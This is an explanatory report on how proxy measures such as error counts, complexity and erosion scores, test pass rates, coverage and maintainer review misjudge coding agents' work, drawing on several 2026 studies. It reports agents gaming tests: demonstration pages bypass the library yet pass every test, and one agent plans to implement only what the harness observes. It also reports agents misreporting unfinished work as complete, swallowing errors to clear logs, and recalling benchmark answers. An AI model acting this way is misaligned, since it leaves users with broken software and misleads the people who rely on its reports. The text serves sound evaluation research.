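Errors that occur while a program runs can disappear in a similar way. A program signals a failure by raising an error, which other code can catch. Catching an error is good practice if the code then does something sensible, such as telling a guest that the bank declined the card. Suppose the booking site's log shows thirty payment errors a day because the bank's server sometimes doesn't respond. An agent told to clear the log can change the code to catch each error and carry on as if the payment had gone through. The next day's log is empty, and thirty guests have confirmations for rooms they haven't paid for. The fault now does more harm, because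 the error used to stop the booking.

Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, describes adding support for GitLab, a code-hosting service, to a small Mac application. The agent wrote functions that request data from GitLab, and each one required an access token, a string that identifies the user. Public data needs no token, so later code called one of these functions with a token that might be missing, and the compiler reported an error. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which changed the call to supply an empty string whenever there was no token.

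The error went away, and the program more or less worked. But the function still wrongly required a token, an empty string now stood for "no token", and all other calls needed the same patch. The right repair was to add a single question mark to the function's declaration, which makes the token optional. Either repair reduces the error count from one to zero. Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote, and this part involved an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. He found that a later model wrote better code, though still "by no means high quality code".

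An agent can also remove the part of the program that produces the errors. If it deletes the booking site's support for discount codes, it also deletes the warnings, errors and branches in that code, so every count improves. Deletion is sometimes right, because old codebases contain a lot of unused code, but the counts fall by the same amount whether or not guests needed the feature.

### Why unequal errors should not be added together

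Even when every removal is a real repair, the total can mislead because it counts minor and serious problems equally. Suppose the booking application has eleven known problems. Ten are unused imports, lines that load code the program never needs. The other is a missing check that lets two guests book the same room for the same night. An agent can cut the count by 91% by deleting the ten imports in a minute, while an agent that spends the night fixing the double booking cuts it by only 9%.

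Listing serious problems separately by name is safer than weighting all problems by severity and adding them up. If an unused import counts as 1 and a double booking as 10, the two agents earn equal credit. A weight of 1,000 would fix this, but only because somebody already knew how much the missing check mattered. Tools usually assign severity by rule, and breaking the same rule can be harmless on a page that sets the site's colours and serious on the page that takes payments. A weighted total also implies that enough unused imports would be as bad as a double booking, which no hotel would accept.

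An agent with limited time will also tend to fix the easy problems first. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) had agents clean up three open-source codebases by working through SonarQube's list of issues. The number of issues fell by between 72% and 88%, but cognitive complexity per thousand lines fell by only 5% to 9%. Many of the edits were small, such as merging repeated text or deleting commented-out code. The agents broke up some very large methods, but that mostly spread the complexity over more methods, and they declined to fix a handful of the largest.

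### The erosion index

An average complexity score can hide one enormous function among hundreds of tiny ones, so some researchers measure how concentrated the complexity is. One such measure is the erosion index in SlopCodeBench, a benchmark that Orlanski and colleagues published in 2026, in which an agent writes a program and then extends its own code several times as the specification grows. According to Trivedi and Schmitt's summary of the results, the agents' code became wordier and less structured, and ended up 2.3 times as long as code that humans maintained.

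Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, adapted the index for an experiment. Let c be the cyclomatic complexity of a function and n its number of lines, leaving out blank lines and comments. The function's complexity mass is c·√n. Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

E = (sum of c·√n over functions with c > 10) / (sum of c·√n over all functions).

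An erosion of 0 means that no function exceeds the threshold, and an erosion of 1 means that every function does.

A function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines has a mass of 16 · √100 = 160. If the rest of the program consists of simple functions whose masses also add up to 160, erosion is 160/320 = 0.5. Splitting the large function into two, with complexities of 8 and 9, reduces erosion to 0 because neither exceeds 10. But the program still makes all the same decisions, with the original function's 15 branches now divided into 7 in one new function and 8 in the other.

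The split may still be an improvement, but erosion is 0 whether or not it is. If one half works out the price and the other the refund, each can have a clear name and its own tests, and a programmer who wants to change the refund rules can ignore the pricing. If the agent just cut the function in the middle, a reader has to follow the same logic across two places.

### Showing agents the complexity of their own code

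Chapados and colleagues tested whether giving an agent such numbers while it works leads it to write simpler code. They ran each task under five conditions. In one, the agent received no feedback. In another, it received a written reminder after every turn in which it changed code, with general advice such as simplifying nested logic and splitting functions by responsibility. The other three conditions added a complexity report, a test coverage report, or both to the same reminder. The complexity report listed each changed function whose complexity exceeded the limit of 6, with an instruction to bring it under that limit. The coverage report listed changed functions containing lines that the agent's own tests never ran.

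The reminder condition works like a placebo in a drug trial. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether the numbers themselves had an effect or whether any regular reminder about quality would have worked as well.

The researchers tested four models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on three Python programming benchmarks. In Commit0, agents rebuilt 25 software libraries from their specifications. In SlopCodeBench, they worked through 35 problems with three to eight stages each. In SWE-EVO, they made 35 updates across six existing projects, each taking a project to its next release. The table gives erosion with the reminder alone and the change when agents also received the complexity report.

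| Model | Commit0, reminder only | Commit0, change with complexity report | SlopCodeBench, reminder only | SlopCodeBench, change with complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.123 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM | 0.231 | −0.120 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Haiku | 0.122 | −0.070 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

On SlopCodeBench, the report removed nearly all the erosion that remained under the reminder, and all eight reductions in the table are statistically significant. On SWE-EVO, where the agents' changes were small relative to the existing code, erosion fell by a few thousandths for most models, significantly for two of the four. The agents acted on the reports, and on SlopCodeBench they went back to between 87% and 94% of the functions listed.

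For one model, Haiku, advice without any measurements lowered erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.383, and the complexity report lowered it by only a further 0.045. The coverage report on its own did not reduce erosion, and on SlopCodeBench it raised erosion for three of the four models. Pushing a model to improve one score can therefore make another worse, even when both are meant to measure good code.

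To check whether the programs worked better, the researchers used held-out tests, which the agent cannot see or run while it works. They detected no effect for any model on any benchmark. This does not rule one out, because on each benchmark the results for at least one model were compatible with a loss of six percentage points or more.

Agents on SlopCodeBench showed signs of doing slightly worse when they received both reports. Averaged over the four models, the share of held-out tests passed was 1.7 points lower than with the reminder alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to +0.1. A joint analysis of all four models put the odds of passing a test at 0.82 times those under the reminder, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.96. When the researchers counted missing results as zero, the average drop grew to 4.0 points, and its interval excluded zero. With the complexity report alone,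 the average difference was +0.3 points, so any harm seems to come from combining the reports.

Chapados and colleagues suggest that the programs were too small to benefit from simpler structure, and that many failures came from misread specifications or missed edge cases in code that was already simple. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. It shows that agents can lower erosion on request, but not whether lower erosion makes programs more reliable.

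### Undoing the splits

Agents can lower erosion just by splitting functions, as in the example above, so the researchers recalculated it with the splits undone. They inlined each function that was called from only one place in a program, meaning they treated its code as part of its caller. In the example, if the half with complexity 9 is called only from the other half, inlining puts all 15 branches back into one function, and erosion returns to 0.5.

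Most of the improvement in erosion depended on moving code into separate functions. After inlining, only 3% to 46% of the difference in erosion remained on Commit0, depending on the model and the reports it received. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. A larger share remained for Haiku, but it had very little erosion to reduce.

Most of the improvement may still have been real. Inlining undoes useful splits along with useless ones, and the researchers applied it under both conditions, including to functions that the libraries' original authors had written. They present it as a sensitivity check, not an estimate of what splitting caused. They also inspected the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs by hand and judged that 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts.

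Splitting alone cannot change the total number of branches. On SlopCodeBench, that total fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models, so their programs did become somewhat simpler. On Commit0, it fell by 16% for Luna but hardly changed for DeepSeek or GLM, whose erosion had fallen by about half under the complexity report. For those two models, the fall in erosion came far more from rearranging code than from removing branches.

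Two of the three authors work at Nera Software, and the reports came from the authors' own tool. They did publish the inlining results, which make their main finding look less impressive.

### When one score is both guide and outcome

*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) reports a larger experiment on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. An agent refactored each of 24,620 single-file programs twice. The programs were solutions to programming contests in C++, Java and Python. In the unguided run, the agent decided for itself what to improve. In the guided run, it could repeatedly consult a tool from the company CodeScene that lists a file's design problems and gives the file a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10. The agent could not see the programs' tests in either run.

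The researchers called a refactoring effective if the program still compiled, passed its tests and had a higher CodeHealth score than before.

| Share of runs, unguided → guided | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes its tests | 62.1% → 59.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 82.4% → 78.7% |
| CodeHealth improves | 30.6% → 69.6% | 46.9% → 81.8% | 43.0% → 77.2% |
| Both (effective refactoring) | 17.6% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% | 34.4% → 60.3% |

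Guidance raised the rate of effective refactoring by 21 to 26 percentage points and changed the kinds of edits the agent made. Without guidance, renaming variables made up 41% of its edits in Java and 57% in Python. With guidance, it more often moved part of a long function into a new one. In Java, the share of these edits rose from 6% to 45%.

The table also shows that CodeHealth can improve even when the program fails, so judging by CodeHealth alone would count these failures as successes. In C++, CodeHealth improved in 69.6% of the guided runs but only 42.8% were effective, so in about 27% of guided runs the score went up and the program failed, compared with 13% of unguided runs. Java shows almost the same pattern, and in Python the share rose from about 9% without guidance to 17% with it.

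Whether guidance helped depended on the state of the file at the start. The researchers estimated break-even scores of 4.9 for C++, 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python. Guidance made an effective refactoring more likely on healthier files, those above these scores, and less likely on files below them. It hurt on the lower-scoring files mainly because the agent attempted larger changes to tangled code and broke it more often. When these larger changes worked, they improved the score more than unguided changes did.

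The break-even points are rough. Only 10 of the 5,000 Python files started below a score of 6. In C++, the server that supplied the scores crashed in 575 guided runs, more often on the unhealthier files, and the researchers counted each crash as a failed refactoring. Some of the harm on poor C++ files therefore came from these crashes. The experiment used only one fairly small model, so the break-even points may not carry over to stronger ones.

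The guided runs used 3.0 to 5.4 times as many tokens as the unguided runs. More of them succeeded, so they used only 1.7 to 3.2 times as many tokens per effective refactoring. In one guided run, the agent rewrote a file several times without changing its score of 9.68, then stopped because it judged the remaining issue to be inherent to the problem. Stopping was sensible, and an instruction to reach 10 would have ruled it out.

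The main weakness of the experiment is that the agent in the guided runs could consult CodeHealth, the same score that partly determined whether it had succeeded. Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the gains as improvements under CodeHealth, not as proof of better maintainability (how easily people can later understand, change and extend the code). They point out that earlier studies had linked the score to defects and development speed. But those studies don't show that the link holds once an agent works to raise the score.

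The list of remaining problems gives a reason for doubt, because the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825 in the guided Java runs. When an agent moves code into a new function, it has to pass that function the data it needs, so long functions had become short functions with long lists of inputs. Unguided runs caused the same problem at a lower rate. Markus Borg, one of the authors, works for CodeScene.

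### Whether better scores make later work easier

People usually want clean code because someone will have to change it. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how easily code can be changed, using a method called CodeThread. The researchers took existing benchmarks in which an agent resolves a real issue in a codebase, emptied the functions involved, and had an agent write them again. This gave them two versions of the code, one by the original human programmers and one by the agent. Both passed the tests for existing behaviour. An agent then tried to resolve the original issue in each version.

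Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, where GLM 4.7 resolved 45.2% of issues when it built on human code and 32.0% when it built on agent code. Three of the other four comparisons favoured agent code and one was a tie. The clearest result in favour of agent code, a gain of 6.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes from only 16 tasks. The researchers ran each task once per condition, so small gaps in either direction may be due to chance.

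They then looked for differences between the tasks that an agent could resolve only on human code and those it could resolve only on agent code. None of the four static measures of the inherited code distinguished the two groups. The odds ratio for cyclomatic complexity was 0.92, where 1 means no relationship, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.61. An interval that wide doesn't rule out a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the idea that complexity scores explain the gap.

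Changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were more informative. When the agent's version differed from the human one in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. Typically the agent's code rejected an input that the original accepted, or returned an empty default where the original raised an error. The second kind resembles the booking site's swallowed payment errors, where the code looks clean and passes its tests but the failure turns up later somewhere else. An AI judge identified these differences, and the researchers checked only 50 of its labels by hand. The judge traced the failed test to such a difference in about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained. The size of the later change and the difficulty of the task also mattered, but all the factors together predicted the outcome only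 modestly.

Evidence from real projects is more favourable to agents. Kraishan followed pull requests that five commercial agents and a comparison group of humans submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. Maintainers reverted 11.5% of the human changes within 90 days of merging, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin. The other three agents' revert rates did not differ clearly from the human rate. These figures don't contradict CodeThread, because the projects had reviewers and people may have given agents easier tasks. They suggest that code quality varies too much between agents to judge all agent code together.

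Trivedi and Schmitt asked the reverse question, whether cleaner code helps the agent that works on it. They cleaned up three codebases and had agents make three clean ones messier, which gave them six pairs that behaved alike but differed in SonarQube issues and cognitive complexity. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner code and ten times on the messier code. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, which is no meaningful difference. But on the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

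The saving is an average over very uneven results. Work on the cleaner code used fewer input tokens on 16 of the 27 tasks where the researchers expected cleanliness to matter, and more on the other 11. In a typical set of ten identical attempts, the highest input token count was about 2.5 times the lowest. Both authors work for SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube, and they chose the codebases and wrote the tasks. Their finding that cleanliness made no difference to the pass rate is somewhat more credible because it doesn't help the company sell its tools.

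Two of their tasks suggest when splitting functions is worthwhile. In the BCEL library, the clean-up replaced two methods of several hundred lines each with short ones that each call about ten named helpers. Agents could then search for the helper they needed, and they used 35% fewer input tokens on a task in that part of the code. In the Genie program, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic without changing it. Agents working on the cleaned version had more places to read and used 8% more input tokens, a difference small enough to be noise. The clean-up reduced SonarQube's issue count by 74% in BCEL and 88% in Genie.

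## Passing tests as the definition of finished work

Code can have few warnings and low complexity and still not work. Finding out whether it works requires running it, which tests do automatically. The absence of failing tests in the developer's morning report was therefore better evidence that the code worked than the counts of lines and warnings were. But it was still a numeric proxy. With coding agents it is often also a target, because companies train agents to pass tests and users tell them to keep working until the tests pass.

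### What a test checks

A test runs part of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Programmers call the comparison an assertion. On the booking site, one test might book a room for £200, cancel it eight days before arrival and assert that the refund is £200. If the site refunds £100, the test fails. The pass rate is the share of tests that pass.

Writing more code does not by itself improve test results, because a compiler that can't build any programs fails its tests no matter how long it is. Tests also catch damage that other scores miss. In the CodeHealth experiment, for example, some programs' scores rose even though the agent had broken them.

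But each test tries one case. If guests can choose among 365 arrival dates, 30 lengths of stay, four party sizes and three discount codes, there are 131,400 possible bookings, not counting time zones or two guests booking at once. A suite of 300 tests covers a small fraction of them. Programmers can make a small sample more useful by testing where mistakes are likely, such as a cancellation exactly seven days ahead, but only for mistakes they have thought of. A test also checks only what it asserts, so the refund test would still pass if the site sent the £200 to another guest's card.

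The expected result depends on somebody's reading of the task. If an agent misunderstands the refund policy and writes both the function and its test, the two will agree on the wrong amount. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that build on their own code over many steps, found that agents typically stopped once the supplied tests or their own tests passed, and that their own tests confirmed their misreadings. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout engine that passed every test the agent could see but gave the wrong size to floats, which are boxes that text flows around. Only 2 of the visible tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

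The agents' own reports did not reliably mention shortcomings in their work. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned them in 68% of the steps it failed and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

### Test coverage as a proxy

Teams often judge how thorough a test suite is by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. If the tests run 900 lines out of 1,000, coverage is 90%. The other 100 lines are certainly untested, so low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is much weaker evidence of thoroughness because a test can run a line without checking what it does. Deleting the assertion from the refund test, for example, leaves coverage unchanged, but the test then passes for any refund amount. An agent told to reach 90% coverage could do it with tests that call nearly every function and check nothing.

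*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares pull requests by agents and humans, recommends that reviewers check whether a changed test still contains an assertion. It also warns that coverage measures that look alike can differ in which tests and lines they attribute to a change, so two studies' percentages may not be comparable.

Even a test with an assertion can check the wrong thing. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example in Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text back and send it out in batches, and a "flush" command sends whatever is waiting. In one part of Django this command had no effect, and the task was to repair it. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes more text and then asserts that a flush reached the underlying output. A patch (a small code change) by the model Qwen3-Coder left the flush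 command broken and instead made every write flush automatically. The test passed because its writes triggered a flush, which satisfied the assertion. The patch also caused a new error whenever the output had no flush command of its own.

An easy check is to run new tests on the old code, because a test of a fix should fail before the fix is made. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did this for agents' performance fixes that projects had already accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was not evidence that the program had become faster. In a separate measurement of 30 accepted fixes, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

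FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, applies the same check to tests that agents write (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The check would not have caught the Django patch, though, because the official test did fail on the original code.

Coverage is more useful as a guide to where tests are missing. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes this use in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read. Another agent wrote the tests, using line coverage to decide which parts of the program to explore next. Each test also had to pass on the real program and fail on a dummy one.

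### A perfect score for an unused library

Good tests can still mislead when an agent can run them while it works. In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents for a library, which is code that other programmers can build into their own applications. The agents had to rebuild an existing table component, with rows that users can select and sort. The original used React and the new version had to use Angular, both toolkits for web interfaces. The agents could look up any detail of the original's behaviour in its source code. Their instructions asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out a single large demonstration.

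The researchers scored the results with 222 tests that operate a table in a web browser and compare its behaviour with the original's. A library does nothing visible until a page uses it, so the tests ran on demonstration pages that displayed the table. The original passed all 222 tests, and a faithful copy would too. Agents with access to the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but never its code.

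The experiment had three conditions. In one, the agents had no access to the tests and decided for themselves when they had finished. In another, they could run the tests, which their instructions described as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they could run the tests under looser instructions, which dropped that warning and told them to stop once the tests passed and they had covered what the task required. The agents were GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Each model completed three runs in each condition, for a total of 18.

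The researchers then checked whether the demonstration pages used the library, something the tests could not detect. They looked at four functions: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a function as bypassing the library if the page had its own code for it and the library's version was unused or missing.

| Model and condition | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Functions bypassing the library in each run, out of 4 |
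|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests as an aid | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT, tests as an aid | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT, looser instructions | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote their own tests, but these did not check what happens when someone clicks and drags. One agent considered a fuller browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

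With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, two with Claude and five with GPT-5.5, at least one function bypassed the library. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In another, the agent reported that it had implemented the component library, but the library had no working code for selecting, sorting or resizing. In the remaining run, the agent never used the tests. It built a library, reviewed it and stopped after about nine minutes, scoring 161, in the same range as the runs without tests.

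To confirm which libraries were unused, the researchers replaced a library's code for one function with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing, and reran that function's tests. If the page uses the library, some of those tests should fail. A Claude run and a GPT-5.5 run had both scored 222, which included all 29 tests of column resizing. When the researchers disabled resizing in Claude's library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. When they disabled it in GPT-5.5's library, all 29 still passed, because the code that resized the columns was in the demonstration page. The researchers ran this check on all 12 functions where they had found an unused library version and on three where the page used the library, and every result matched their earlier finding.

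The Claude result also shows how much a count of passing tests can overstate a feature's quality. Seventeen of the 29 resizing tests passed on a table whose columns could no longer change width, presumably because those tests check other details.

The tests were sound. A proper library could pass all of them, and Claude's did in four of its six runs with access to them. But the score did not depend on where the code was, so a page with its own copy of the code passed as easily. Lack of time doesn't explain the result, because Claude worked for 65 to 221 minutes with the tests and for 17 to 27 minutes without them. Even in the four good runs, it left out things it had included when it had no tests to run, such as the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 test files of its own.

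Ma and colleagues discuss whether the agents were gaming the tests or failed to see the problem. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the testing software), which suggests that it was aiming only to pass the tests. The agents' confident closing messages suggest that they did not notice what was missing. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

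The study is also small, covering one task and one product, and the researchers say it shows that the problem exists, not how common it is. The difference between the models may be due to chance. If both were equally likely to bypass the library, a gap at least as large as five runs against two would still occur about one time in four. The runs without tests are an imperfect comparison because the researchers, rather than the agents, wrote the demonstration pages and connected them to each library, so those agents had no opportunity to bypass it. In one case the researchers' page at first did work that the library should have done, and correcting this lowered the score from 170 to 148.

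*AgentSWE* (2026) found a similar problem in a different kind of task, where coding agents had to build other agents to order. The coding agents often fitted their work to the visible cases and delivered programs that did not work, even though the code looked complete.

### Whether maintainers would accept the change

In an established project, a change that passes the tests usually still needs approval from a maintainer, who decides what enters the codebase. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for coding agents, omits that step. It consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue's description and the code from before the fix, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests.

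In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how maintainers judged such patches. Four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, accepting each one or requesting changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each pull request. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and METR's main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

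Maintainers differ in their standards, so they may reject a good patch. To allow for this, METR included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted score of 50%.

This division assumes that maintainers accept 68% of the model's patches that are as good as the human ones and reject all the others. If a share q of the model's patches is that good, maintainers accept 0.68q of the total, and dividing by 0.68 gives q. If they also accept some worse patches, the true share of good ones is lower than the adjusted score.

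On the adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's (34.9 points without the adjustment), and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR also tried an easier standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness about final details does not explain the gap.

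Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking something else or failing to solve the issue, even though the tests had passed. An earlier study by Wang, Pradel and Liu, which Ma and colleagues cite, gives a possible reason. It found that 29.6% of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests behaved differently from the human solution.

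Pass rates can also hide improvement. The main change METR saw between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was better code quality, which the tests do not measure. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

The gap looks larger still when METR converts the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR considers the exact values unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but it considers the large difference robust.

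There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a much larger standard error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

METR warns against treating its result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually receive comments and revise their work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. However, maintainers might have accepted old human patches more readily if they recognised them, which would have raised the baseline and widened the gap.

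FrontierCode comes closest to updating METR's study with newer models, though it is not a replication. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse to merge a solution. A solution with any of those faults scores zero. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model they tested, scored 51.8% on the whole set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. We can't compare these scores with METR's, because the tasks are deliberately difficult and the maintainers' written criteria replace a fresh review of each patch. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent, Devin.

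The newer benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) also tests more than whether code works. More than half of its pass-or-fail criteria cover other things, so an agent can fail for not mentioning a risk or for overstating what it has done. Even the strongest agents pass only about half of their attempts.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

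That percentage applies to problems selected because a model often failed them, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set, but the audit left 362 problems unchecked.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue in the project pylint was a request for a tool to read type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the benchmark tested all three although it described only one.

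Such faults can make a programming benchmark measure memory instead of skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions or task descriptions. If a model without such knowledge can't solve the 82 faulty problems, it can't score above about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

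OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew this advice in July after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The 445 unflagged tasks did not receive this review, so some faults may have gone uncounted.

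OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and so had a stake in the result, but an outsider reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audits the whole set and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Broken" is a broader category because it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little and could accept an incomplete solution.

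The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or prior knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

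The audits also matter for METR's study, which counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. METR checked this assumption on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but it did not choose those issues at random. If the tests rejected valid patches more often than that, METR's figures understate how much of the models' work maintainers would accept.

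### What better tests can and cannot fix

Better tests would have prevented many of these failures. Twenty more visible tests of floats would probably have exposed the layout engine's mistake. Gao caught the faulty Django patch by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit one. The Microsoft researchers could have caught the unused libraries by loading each one into a page that the agent had not written. Keeping some tests hidden also helps, because an agent can't keep revising its work until it passes them.

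People can write such tests only for failures they anticipate. The Django test looked adequate until a patch passed it in an unexpected way. Once a team adds a test for one shortcut and lets the agent run it, a full pass rate again doesn't show whether the agent has taken a different shortcut.

Stricter tests also reject more good work. Suppose the developer adds a test requiring every refund to go through a function called `calculate_refund`, so that an agent can't copy the rule onto the cancellation page. The test would stop the copying, but it would also fail a sound design that used a different name, as happened with pylint. FrontierCode tries to avoid this by having a language model adapt the tests to each solution's names and wording. That should reduce wrongful failures, but the result depends partly on the model's judgement about which differences matter.

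Some faults do not affect a program's present behaviour, so no test of that behaviour can find them. In one FrontierCode task, an agent had to send every warning message through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of these warnings would be saved. The maintainer's criteria rule this solution out. A team can automate a check for this pattern, but only after somebody decides that the pattern matters.

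Tests of later changes, such as the follow-up tasks in CodeThread, can reveal some of these faults, but only for the changes the researchers try. A test suite also can't detect when the intended behaviour is itself a mistake. If the booking form requires a passport number that the hotel doesn't need, the test for that field will pass even though guests may give up.

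## Checklists and weighted rubrics

A checklist can cover anything that somebody thinks to write down, including work that no program can check. The developer could put the unnecessary passport field on her to-do list, even though no test would flag it. If her list had 40 items and the agent closed 31 of them overnight, she might reasonably conclude that the work was about three-quarters done.

### What a closed item shows

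The share of closed items, like a count of warnings, gives minor and serious work equal weight. It also depends on how finely someone divided the work. If the developer lists twelve help pages separately and the double-booking fault once, the help pages together count twelve times as much as the fault.

An agent can also meet the wording of a checklist item without doing what the developer intended. For "let guests change their dates", it might add a form that shows the new dates on the screen but never sends them to the hotel. The developer could rule this out by writing "a guest can change the dates, and the hotel's calendar shows the new ones", but only if she foresaw the problem.

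The list omits whatever she did not foresee. Few people would think to write "keep the price visible while guests choose a room" until a redesign had hidden the price. An agent could complete all 40 items and still leave the site worse than before, and the list would not show it.

Lists are still useful, especially for agents that work for hours. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long project takes many sessions, and each starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts who arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. In the post's experiment, as Anthropic later described it, one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files to inform the next session. The list had more than 200 entries,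 according to Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the post.

Another summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes the failures that led to this design. Agents in later sessions found a partly built application and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Agents also often marked features complete without testing them from start to finish.

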